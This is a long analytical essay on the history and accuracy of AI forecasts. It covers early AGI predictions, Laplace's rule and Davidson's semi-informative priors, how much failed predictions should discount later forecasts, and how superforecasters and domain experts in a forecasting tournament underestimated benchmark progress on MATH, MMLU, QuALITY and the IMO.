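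Muehlhauser has stronger grounds for doubting that Minsky made the most extreme prediction in the usual stories about AI hype. In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot his article was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

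### How widespread the early optimism was

Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. Even then, many well-informed people were unconvinced. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines clever enough to take over were "a long way in the future". At a 1961 panel discussion, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Minsky failed to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, who asked how long he would have to wait for the results they were promising. Most early papers on AI included no forecast, so the published predictions may overrepresent the optimists.

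In the earliest known survey, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. These answers were far more cautious than Simon's or Minsky's. Even so, more than half of the respondents chose a period that had ended by the close of 2022, though the largest group could still have been right.

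Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades. AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, but the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. Researchers who remembered the earlier disappointments tried to restrain it. In 1984, near the height of the enthusiasm, a panel of senior researchers warned of an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding after inflated expectations. The collection of forecasts Muehlhauser used contains only three dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

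Team 341 described about 75 years with "many optimistic predictions", which makes the optimism sound more continuous than it was. Much of it came from a small number of people in the first two decades, and their successors learned from the failure.

Critics of AI also made mistakes. Mortimer Taube, a librarian who wrote one of the first books against AI, argued in 1961 that computers could not translate between languages because translation requires intuition. Muehlhauser found his arguments poor. He was much more impressed by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose 1965 report criticised the AI methods of the time for what Muehlhauser considers largely the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists after less than 15 hours of study in the 1960s, but would probably have sided with the sceptics after more than 40. If so, a careful reader could have seen that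 the early predictions relied on weak methods, without any record of past failures. But Muehlhauser already knew how the predictions had turned out, and he admits that he cannot be sure what he would have believed.

### Counting the predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to count AI predictions rather than rely on famous examples. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, usually taking the midpoint when the predictor had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common.

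Fifteen of the dates had passed by 2012, and all fifteen predictions had failed. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because until human-level AI exists, a prediction of its date can fail or remain open but cannot succeed. Suppose that in 1970 ten people predict when AI will arrive, one for 1980, one for 1990 and so on up to 2070, and that it arrives in 2050. An observer in 2022 would find five failures, no successes and five open predictions, including the one that was exactly right.

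More than a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. The 15 failed predictions showed a similar pattern, so Armstrong and Sotala thought the newer predictions might suffer from the same biases. The evidence did not support another idea they tested, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictors chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

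Their most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that it came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which is different from whether an expert made it. Five people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

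| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The table is evidence against team 340's claim that "AI experts and enthusiasts" shared a record of extreme optimism, though Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. Futurists and researchers who had chosen to work on AGI gave early dates, but AI researchers in general were only about half as likely as the AGI researchers to expect human-level AI within 10 to 25 years.

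The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in an edited version of the same collection came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom one blogger had interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection worked for an institute with ties to the futurists' circle, so they may have included the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. A search that began among machine-learning researchers might have produced different results.

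AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* gives two good reasons to expect published dates to be too early: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. But it judges that predictions about AI may still be fairly informative. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone forecasting a date for AI should be much less certain of it, which means giving more weight to both early and late dates rather than moving every forecast later.

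### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, began testing how well people could forecast AI over a few years. He commissioned forecasters on Hypermind, a crowd forecasting platform, to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that require a written answer. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams.

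The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% by mid-2022, but it was 50.3%. The result on MMLU was also far above the range they had thought likely. Steinhardt wrote that he and the experts he had spoken to informally had underestimated progress too.

An XPT participant cited the MATH figures when forecasting that benchmark and reached the opposite conclusion to the teams that distrusted optimism: "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

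The error on MATH was so large partly because of timing. Google's Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50% in a single step, at about the time of the deadline. If Google had published it a month or two later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters could have given some probability to much higher scores, and they treated a result like Minerva's as almost impossible. The timing of one deadline also cannot explain why they underestimated scores on MMLU.

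Although forecasters underestimated some kinds of progress, they expected too much improvement in robustness (how well a system copes with inputs altered to mislead it), according to Steinhardt's summary of the first year, quoted on the wiki page *Jacob Steinhardt*.

A longer comparison gives a similarly mixed result. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers had also predicted when AI would reach specific milestones. Levermore (2023) checked their answers a few months after the tournament and judged that AI had advanced faster than they expected at generating text and writing programs, and more slowly at playing games and in robotics. He thought the researchers had been somewhat successful at predicting which areas would advance fastest.

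### Which predictions were too early and which too late

A forecaster who had looked up all these records by October 2022 could have compared the following cases. Levermore's assessment is not included because it came later.

| What people predicted | How far ahead | Cases checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date for human-level AI, in predictions collected by 2012 | Mostly decades | 15 | All too early |
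| Human-level AI, in the 1972 survey | Up to 50 years or more | 67 | More than half too early |
| Technology and society in 2019, by Kurzweil | 20 years | 105 | About two-thirds false or weakly false |
| AI developments by a set date, on Metaculus | Under a year | 41 | Somewhat too early |
| AI-related numbers, on Metaculus | Varied | 16 | Evenly divided |
| The best score on MATH in mid-2022 | About ten months | 1 | Far too low |

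The teams' claim best fits predicted dates for human-level AI, which mattered most for the Bostrom question. It fits forecasts of narrow abilities much less well. People set dates too early when they predicted a machine that could do everything, or a change in how millions of people live, which requires customers as well as inventions. They were too cautious about the top score on the MATH benchmark, which one research group could raise by publishing a single result.

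None of these samples is large or random. The 15 failed dates came from a collection with a known bias towards one social circle, the 105 statements came from one author, and MATH is one benchmark in one year. Older forecasting exercises add little evidence. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to judge.

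The comparison has another weakness that more cases of the same kind would not fix. A forecast that looks decades ahead can't be checked until decades later, so the failed dates for human-level AI came mostly from people who had never seen a large neural network. The forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores were made in 2021. The direction of the errors may have changed because the 2021 forecasts looked less far ahead, because they were about test scores, or because AI had begun to improve faster. In October 2022, the record was not enough to tell these explanations apart.

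## How much should a record of failed predictions lower a forecast?

Forecasters can use AI's disappointing past to lower a forecast in two ways. In the waiting argument, they count the years in which researchers tried and failed to build AGI, and infer that success in any one year is unlikely. In the track-record argument, they count people's wrong predictions about AGI, and infer that similar people deserve little trust now.

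The waiting argument depends on the number of years without AGI, while the track record argument depends on what researchers predicted. The waiting argument would support the same forecast whether a thousand people or nobody had promised in 1960 that AGI would exist by 1980. If researchers had worked for decades without predicting anything, there would be no track record to hold against them.

In the passages that Hadshar quotes, the teams argued from bad predictions, or from the people who made them, to conclusions about when AGI would arrive. Those conclusions need a starting estimate, which distrust of other people cannot provide.

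### The chance after 66 years without success

The waiting argument is most useful to someone who knows little about AI, because it doesn't depend on a theory of intelligence or on trusting anyone's predictions. Capable people had been trying to build AGI since the 1950s, with more and more computing power. If the problem had been easy, one of them would probably have solved it.

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to turn a record of past outcomes into a probability. His example was the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AGI, his rule of succession assumes that the chance of success is unknown but the same every year, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the first attempt. After *m* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(*m*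 + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one success and one failure before the count began.

To find the chance of success within *n* further years, a forecaster first multiplies the chances of failing in each of them:

(*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2) × (*m* + 2)/(*m* + 3) × … × (*m* + *n*)/(*m* + *n* + 1) = (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1).

Each denominator cancels the next numerator. Subtracting the result from 1 leaves *n*/(*m* + *n* + 1).

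Davidson (2021) applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He counted from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people treat as the start of AI research. With 64 years without AGI by the end of 2020, he got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Neither he nor the teams published figures for the tournament's dates, but with 66 years without AGI by the end of 2022, the same formula gives a chance of about 11% by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 54% by 2100.

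| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 (author's calculation) | 11% | 29% | 54% |
| Superforecasters' median on the Bostrom question | 1.0% | 20.5% | 74.8% |

The superforecasters' forecasts were far below the rule's for 2030 and well above it for 2100. Bostrom might not affirm AGI as soon as it arrived, but a two-year delay would only lower the rule's 11% to 8%, so the 66 failures alone are not enough to bring a forecast down to 1%.

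Under Laplace's rule, the yearly chance of AGI falls as failures accumulate, from 1.5% in 2023 to 0.7% in 2100. The superforecasters' medians instead imply a yearly chance that rises, from about 0.1% before 2030 to 1.1% between 2030 and 2050 and 2.3% for the rest of the century. Someone could reach such figures by believing that much work remained in 2022 and that researchers would probably finish it by 2100. Neither belief follows from the number of failed years, which would be the same whether researchers were close to AGI or far from it.

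Davidson built models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. But after a few decades it comes within a factor of two of the yearly chance in his simpler model, because he made no assumption about how many steps were left. To get a much lower figure for the near future, a forecaster has to assume that several steps remain.

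Davidson himself thought this kind of calculation gives figures that are too high for the next few years, because it ignores how far existing systems fall short of AGI. That is a good reason to go below 11% for 2030, but a forecaster who relies on it has to defend it with evidence about the AI systems of 2022.

### The choice of prior

Laplace's rule gives inflated probabilities. For someone in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The result also depends on how long an attempt lasts. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% if each attempt takes two years and 99% if each takes a month.

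Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with estimates based on how hard other ambitious projects had been. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is the probability someone gives before considering a particular piece of evidence. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, and the forecaster keeps Laplace's one imaginary success, the yearly chance falls to 1/(*N* + *m*) after *m* years without success. The chance of success within the next *n* years is then *n*/(*N* + *m* + *n* − 1). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2.

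Four reference classes guided Davidson's choice of *N*:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, and he lowered his estimate to allow for the failures missing from the list.
- Technologies that transformed work and society, which have been rare enough to suggest a yearly chance below 1 in 130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.
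- Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If he gave each of them a generous chance, he would have to expect an implausible number of breakthroughs every decade.

He considered all four arguments fairly weak. He favoured a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. His central estimate of 1 in 300 implies an even chance of success within about 300 years of 1956. The table applies his formula to the tournament's dates.

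| First-year chance and start of the count (author's calculations) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, from 2000 | 26% | 55% | 77% |
| 1 in 100, from 1956 | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| 1 in 300, from 1956 | 2% | 7% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000, from 1956 | 0.7% | 3% | 7% |

None of these rows is close to the superforecasters' medians. A first-year chance of about 1 in 730 would produce their 1% by 2030, but only 9% by 2100.

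Under this formula, failures also lower the forecast little when the prior is already low. After 64 failed years, a yearly chance of 1 in 300 falls to 1 in 364, a drop of about 18%, and a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 falls to 1 in 1,064, a drop of 6%. Someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence for a low chance by 2036. In his model, a chance below about 5% comes mainly from having expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

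The start date matters most when the first-year chance is high. Davidson considered 2000, roughly when computing power comparable with the brain's first became affordable, and 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance by 2036 is 4.8% counting from 2000, 4.2% from 1956 and 2.3% from 1650. A sceptic could count from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, and get 0.22%. This rose to 3.1% when Davidson weighted each year by its technical progress, because a year in the Bronze Age saw far less progress than a year in the twentieth century.

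Years may also be the wrong way to count attempts. Davidson's central figure for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% if each attempt is a fixed percentage increase in the total work that AI researchers have done, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the years up to 2036 would contain many more attempts than the same number of past years. A reader of Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* suggested counting the people interested in the question. If their number keeps doubling until AGI arrives, about half of them live within the last doubling, so one picked at random should expect AGI fairly soon, though the same reasoning would have misled anyone who used it in 1960.

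Davidson combined several of these versions, gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. He thought reasonable choices could give anything from 1% to 18% for 2036. On the Bostrom question, Team 341 quoted his central figures, along with 13% by 2060. The team took them from a summary by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy. The summary also included expert opinion, at 20% by 2036 and 70% by 2100. Karnofsky's own estimate for 2100 was 67%.

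The superforecasters' 74.8% for 2100 is close to Karnofsky's estimate and almost four times Davidson's. If they had relied mainly on the long wait for AGI, they should have been much more doubtful that it would arrive by 2100.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's report, rejected his whole approach, arguing that AI research had no clear first trial, so it made no sense to give that trial a probability. Davidson's method avoids part of this problem because a forecaster can start from the chance of success in the first 20 or 50 years and work back to a yearly figure. But the forecaster still has to choose that chance, and Davidson admits that his reference classes left him with a wide range.

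### Why missed dates do not favour later ones

A missed date does not necessarily make a distant date more likely relative to a near one. Suppose that AGI will arrive in either 2035 or 2090. In either case, every predicted date before 2022 would pass without AGI, so a forecaster who thought 2035 three times as likely as 2090 before seeing the failures should still think so afterwards.

Under Laplace's rule too, the failures since 1956 have ruled out the early dates without changing the relative probabilities of the later ones. The rule makes arrival in 2035 about 2.9 times as likely as arrival in 2090, the same ratio it gave in 1956.

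A forecaster has to share the probability of the eliminated dates among those that remain. Imagine someone in 1956 who gave these chances:

| When AGI arrives | Chance given in 1956 | Chance after no AGI by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | 40% | 0% |
| 2023–2060 | 30% | 50% |
| 2061–2100 | 20% | 33% |
| Later or never | 10% | 17% |

The chance that AGI will arrive by 2100 has fallen from 90% to 83%, but the chance that it will arrive between 2023 and 2060 has risen from 30% to 50%. This person should become slightly more doubtful that AGI will arrive by 2100 and more alert to its arrival in the next few decades.

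In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) explained the same effect with a lost letter. The letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, and is equally likely to be in any of the desk's eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in the desk at all drops to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 17%.

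Each failure raises the chance that the next attempt will succeed in the desk example, but lowers it under Laplace's rule. This is because the searcher knows there are only eight drawers, whereas someone using Laplace's rule does not know how hard the task is and treats each failure as evidence that it is hard. AGI research could resemble either case. Forecasters who believed researchers were working through a limited list of obstacles would have reason to become more hopeful as the list got shorter.

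Missed dates count heavily against someone who was confident of them. In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter supposed that AI had a 90% chance of being possible and, if possible, was equally likely to arrive at any time between 2000 and 2100. If it had not arrived by 2070, the 90% would fall only to 73%. The commenter then supposed that the arrival date followed a bell curve centered on 2050, with a standard deviation of ten years. In that case, reaching 2070 without AI would lower the 90% to 17%.

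The mathematician I. J. Good, one of the early optimists that Muehlhauser (2016) studied, concentrated his predictions around particular dates. In 1962 he guessed that machines would reach the level of a brilliant scientist, and be able to design better machines, in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Both predictions failed, which is strong evidence against Good's views but much weaker evidence against a 2022 forecast that spread the probability over a century.

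### Discounting a source

The track-record argument is strongest when a forecaster cannot judge a technical claim but can check how often the person making it has been right. For example, a generalist may not know whether larger neural networks will lead to AGI, but can find out whether the people who expect this have raised false alarms before.

Suppose a prospector, Clara, tells a farmer there is water under his field. In this district, 10 of every 100 fields have water under them. Clara reports water in 9 of those 10, and wrongly reports it in 27 of the 90 dry fields. She is right in 9 of her 36 reports, so the farmer should raise his estimate from 10% to 25%. If he then learns that she actually reports water in 81 of the 90 dry fields, and so is right in only 9 of 90 reports, he should lower his estimate back to 10%.

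Clara's bad record makes her report worthless, but it is no reason to think the field is drier than others in the district, so the estimate should stay at the district's 10%. It should fall below 10% only if Clara reports water more often in dry fields than in wet ones.

Similarly, a team that stopped trusting AI specialists should have returned to the estimate it would have given without them. That estimate could come from the waiting argument, the state of AI in 2022 or a view about how intelligence works. Distrust could justify ignoring someone who said AGI was ten years away, but it couldn't by itself justify a forecast of "close to 0%" for 2030.

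A forecaster can sometimes correct a source instead of ignoring it. If a builder's jobs always take twice as long as he says, doubling his estimates corrects them. On the advanced AI question, the AI experts' median date was 24 years away and the superforecasters' was 38 years away. Multiplying the experts' waiting time by about 1.6 to correct for optimism would give the superforecasters' date.

The history of AI could not show how much to lower a forecast, because AGI had not arrived and nobody knew how wrong the early predictions would be. Counting from 1960, Simon's 20-year prediction had run for 62 years by 2022, so it was too short by a factor of at least 3.1. Multiplying the experts' median waiting time by that factor would move their forecast to 2096. Predictions in other fields offer little help in choosing a better factor. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that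 people who made long-range forecasts rarely stated how confident they were, and that there was usually no simple method to compare their accuracy with.

### When a discount carries over

A specialist's forecast of AGI based on the growth of computing power belongs to several reference classes: predictions about AI, predictions by experts, predictions about technology and extrapolations from trends. Probability theory doesn't determine which class to use, so anyone who lowers the forecast because of past failures needs a reason to think that whatever caused those failures also affects the new forecast.

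Some causes of failed predictions could persist as the forecasters change. If optimists are more likely than pessimists to become AI researchers, each generation of researchers will be too optimistic, whatever methods it uses. This is the best reason to discount later researchers' forecasts because of Simon's mistakes.

Some causes of failed predictions may disappear when people learn from their mistakes. According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. By 1977 he was saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Someone who discounted the 1977 estimate because of the 1963 one would be correcting an error that McCarthy had already corrected. The specialists of 2022 also knew their field's history, and some of them may have allowed for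 its failed predictions before giving a date.

A forecaster also shouldn't treat every failed prediction as separate evidence. Most of the dates that Muehlhauser examined came from three groups. If the members of one group shared assumptions, a dozen wrong dates from them may be closer to one mistake than to twelve.

Changing the forecasting method can also remove a cause of past errors. Some early researchers believed that a machine able to play great chess would have the core of human intelligence, so progress in chess seemed to bring AGI closer. A forecast based on computing power does not depend on that belief. A sceptic could reply that the forecasters of 2022 were repeating the error with language, by treating the latest task machines had learned as the key to all the others. This objection is serious, but supporting it requires an argument about language models, not just the failure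 of the chess theory.

How much a record of failed predictions should lower a forecast depends at least as much on the question as on the forecaster or the method. A predicted date for AGI can be wrong because of an obstacle in a part of the problem that nobody has attempted yet. For next year's score on a benchmark, the test already exists and current systems have taken it, so the forecaster only has to predict the next improvement. A person could be decades wrong about AGI and still predict that score well, or the reverse.

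Forecasters were sometimes too optimistic about narrow tasks too. Simon was wrong about chess as well as general ability, but his chess prediction looked ten years ahead. The resolved Metaculus questions provided a separate record for forecasts over a few months or years. Prieto calls the evidence of optimism in that record inconclusive, so it gives a forecaster little reason to lower a prediction of next year's scores.

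Anyone who judges people by their records also has to count their successes. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls thinking that several acquaintances were making a mistake by devoting their careers to AI, and says the choice turned out better than he had ever imagined. He chose people who had become prominent, so his examples are selective in the same way as a list of famous failures. A fair record would also include people who made the same choice and whose work came to nothing.

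### The case for a crude discount

A forecaster may still be wise to apply a rough discount without working out its exact basis. Intelligent people can tell persuasive stories about the future that nobody can test for decades, and if most stories that sound flawless turn out to be false, a listener learns little from failing to find a flaw in one. Even Muehlhauser was not certain he would have resisted the optimists of the 1960s. Participants in the tournament had many questions to answer besides the AI ones, and they were reading arguments by people who could win prizes for persuading them.

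Under these conditions, a simple rule such as giving less weight to early dates for AGI could protect a forecaster better than trying to judge each story on its merits. The rule is most useful to someone with little time, no technical training and no early results to check.

The same caution applies to persuasive stories about slow progress. The claim that AGI needs several unknown breakthroughs was also hard to test in 2022, so discounting only the stories about fast progress would bias a forecast toward slow progress. A forecaster who discounts both is left with a broad prior like Davidson's, which gives AGI a more than 1% chance of arriving by 2030 for most of the first-year chances he favoured.

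A crude discount can also last too long. No predicted date for AGI can prove correct before AGI exists, so anyone who waits for a correct one before trusting the specialists will keep discounting their forecasts until AGI arrives. A forecaster can avoid this by deciding in advance which earlier results would end the discount, such as AI systems reaching particular test scores by the dates those specialists predicted.

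## How far did the forecasts of AI progress miss?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Four were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. AI did better on all four than either the superforecasters or the domain experts had expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the September 2025 study that this comparison comes from.

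### The four tests

Three of the four questions were about the best score any AI system would reach on a benchmark (MATH, MMLU or QuALITY). For MATH and MMLU, the organisers wanted forecasts for 2024 and 2030, and only the 2024 forecasts have been tested so far. The fourth was about the year AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The problems in the MATH benchmark come from contests for the strongest high-school students in the United States. When the benchmark came out in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of them. Ajeya Cotra's *Language models surprised us* (2023) reports that the benchmark's developers had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that they expected substantial progress to require better algorithms as well as larger models.

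Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on a sample of the problems, with an hour for 20 problems and all calculations done by hand. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Cotra's post, thought that many of the problems were routine and that the time limit might explain the lower scores. If he is right, a high score on MATH is less impressive than the comparison with students suggests, but the forecasters still got the score wrong.

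On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, random guessing earns about 25%. GPT-3 scored 44% when the benchmark appeared in September 2020. Cotra puts expert level at 89.8%, the score of someone who matches the top 5% of exam takers in every subject. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. The best score on record can't fall, so the result for 2024 was at least that high.

QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long texts. The Metaculus question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* covers only the benchmark's harder questions. SAT-style scoring deducts marks for wrong answers so that guessing gains nothing on average.

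The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics contest for high-school students, who write full proofs for problems that are new each year. Shortly before the July 2025 contest, *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, confirmed that no AI system had yet earned a gold-medal score. AI systems did so that July.

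These results are too old to show what AI can do in late 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult math problems whose answers a computer can check, had already reached 40.7% when forecasts for 2025 resolved.

### The probabilities they gave

The institute compared the groups by the probability they had assigned to each outcome:

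| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The percentages for the three benchmarks make sense only as probabilities of a range of scores, most naturally the achieved score or higher, because a benchmark has so many possible scores that the chance of any exact one is tiny. For example, if a forecaster gave a 10% chance that the best score would be at least 88, and it turned out to be 88, the forecaster assigned 10% to the outcome. For the Olympiad, the equivalent is the chance that AI would win gold in 2025 or earlier.

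On this reading, the averages should be compared with 50%, because a forecaster who was too high as often as too low would average about 50% over many questions. The domain experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was therefore barely a miss, but the superforecasters' 2.3% on the Olympiad was a very large one. For all four outcomes, the domain experts' probabilities were 2.2 to 3.7 times the superforecasters'.

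The AI experts' final median forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 80%, and they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 95%. Since they assigned a 21.4% probability to the actual outcome, the best score was probably between 80% and 95%, which would make their median less than 15 points too low.

Four questions are a small sample, and these four are closely related. Two are about mathematics, and a general improvement in language models could raise the results on all four. If the results were independent, a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate in the long run would average 9.7% or lower, as the superforecasters did, about once in 1,000 sets of four questions. The same forecaster would average 24.6% or lower, as the domain experts did, about once in 25 sets. If the results always rose and fell together, the four questions would amount to one, and the odds would be about one in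 ten and one in four. The true odds are somewhere between these extremes. Bad luck is a more plausible explanation for the domain experts' forecasts than for the superforecasters', but four questions are too few to rule it out for either group.

### Minerva

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were much lower than their final ones. The typical participant submitted a first forecast in July 2022 and a final one in October. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was a score of 55%, meaning they saw only a 5% chance of a higher score.

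Google had already published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, at the end of June. Anyone who knew this and gave 55% as a 95th percentile would have been 95% sure that the best score would rise by less than five points in the next two years. Steinhardt, who had commissioned the Hypermind forecasts, concluded that the superforecasters had failed to predict Minerva, though he allowed that some of them might have run out of time in the first round. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, but he thought this could be because they had heard about Minerva before they submitted.

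Minerva's score was hard to predict from published results. The previous best was still the 7% from January 2021, so a chart of published scores would have shown no progress for almost a year and a half. But Cotra notes that Google's paper on Minerva mentions an unpublished result of about 20%.

Forecasters could still have allowed for a large jump in scores. One commenter on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) pointed out that few people had tried to improve on the first results for MATH, which was a reason to expect a wide range of later scores. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this judgment was made in hindsight.

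The superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts substantially by October. Their initial forecasts would soon have proved too low. They had thought 55% very unlikely for 2024, but by June 2023 OpenAI researchers had reached 69.6% with a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics.

Forecasts about the Olympiad seem to have changed less. Another commenter on Steinhardt's post was surprised that Metaculus's date for an AI gold medal had barely moved after Minerva, and wondered whether this was only because so few people were forecasting it.

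### Steinhardt's evaluation in 2023

In August 2023, Steinhardt evaluated the tournament's forecasts of 2024 MATH and MMLU scores. Those scores were not yet known, so he compared the forecasts with the Metaculus community's latest forecast for 2024. He expected the Metaculus forecast to be more accurate because its users had seen a year of progress that the tournament's participants had not.

Both tournament groups had lower medians than Metaculus, so Steinhardt checked whether they had at least given enough probability to high scores. He looked up the chance, according to Metaculus, that the 2024 score would exceed each group's 95th percentile. If the groups had judged their uncertainty well, this chance should have been around 5%.

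| Group | Chance of passing its 95th percentile on MATH | On MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | About 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | About 15% | 30% |

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters because their median was higher, even though their 95th percentile was closer to it. Steinhardt's median for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, almost the same as the AI experts', but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, and Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a higher score. He thought he had done better because he had practised judging his uncertainty, whereas beginners usually make their ranges too narrow.

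He then ranked Metaculus and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally the forecasters on Hypermind.

Steinhardt's ranking combines two tests. He, Metaculus and Hypermind had each forecast benchmark scores for June 2023, so he could compare those forecasts with real results. The best MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score at the 66th. The tournament had no question about 2023, so he could judge its participants only by how far their forecasts were from Metaculus's. If Metaculus had been too optimistic about 2024, both groups of participants would have looked worse than they were.

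Hypermind came last because of one benchmark, MMLU. Its forecasters did well on MATH, where Steinhardt thought they had beaten both Metaculus and him. On MMLU, their median forecast was 72.5%, and the result was far outside the range they had thought likely. Steinhardt had told them a month earlier that their forecast was too low, since he estimated that combining the methods behind two existing models would already give 74.2%.

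The 2024 results ranked the tournament's two groups in the same order as Steinhardt had, and suggest that his method was reasonably fair to the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave the MATH and MMLU outcomes probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2%, only a little above 5%, so the scores were close to the top of the range they had considered plausible, as Metaculus had thought quite possible.

At least one participant learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did. He withdrew from the MMLU question and some others instead of using the score to improve the forecast. Other people later argued over whether he should have used it. One wanted the most accurate forecast possible, and another thought that using the score would have betrayed the people who had shared it with him in confidence.

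### Other forecasts of AI progress

A year before he evaluated the tournament, Steinhardt guessed in *AI forecasting one year in* that the median machine-learning researcher would have missed the 2022 benchmark results by even more than Hypermind's professional forecasters did. In 2021 he had been surprised that those forecasters expected a score above 50% on MATH by 2025, and he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

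Steinhardt's first impression that machine-learning researchers underestimated progress came from casual conversations, and he had no registered predictions to check it against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, is less cautious and presents these early underestimates as a finding of his experiment. It reports that the researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Some of this improvement may come from the switch from casual conversations to the tournament, where specialists gave careful numbers and could earn money for being right. He also thought that specialists who volunteer to make forecasts may be better at it than those who don't.

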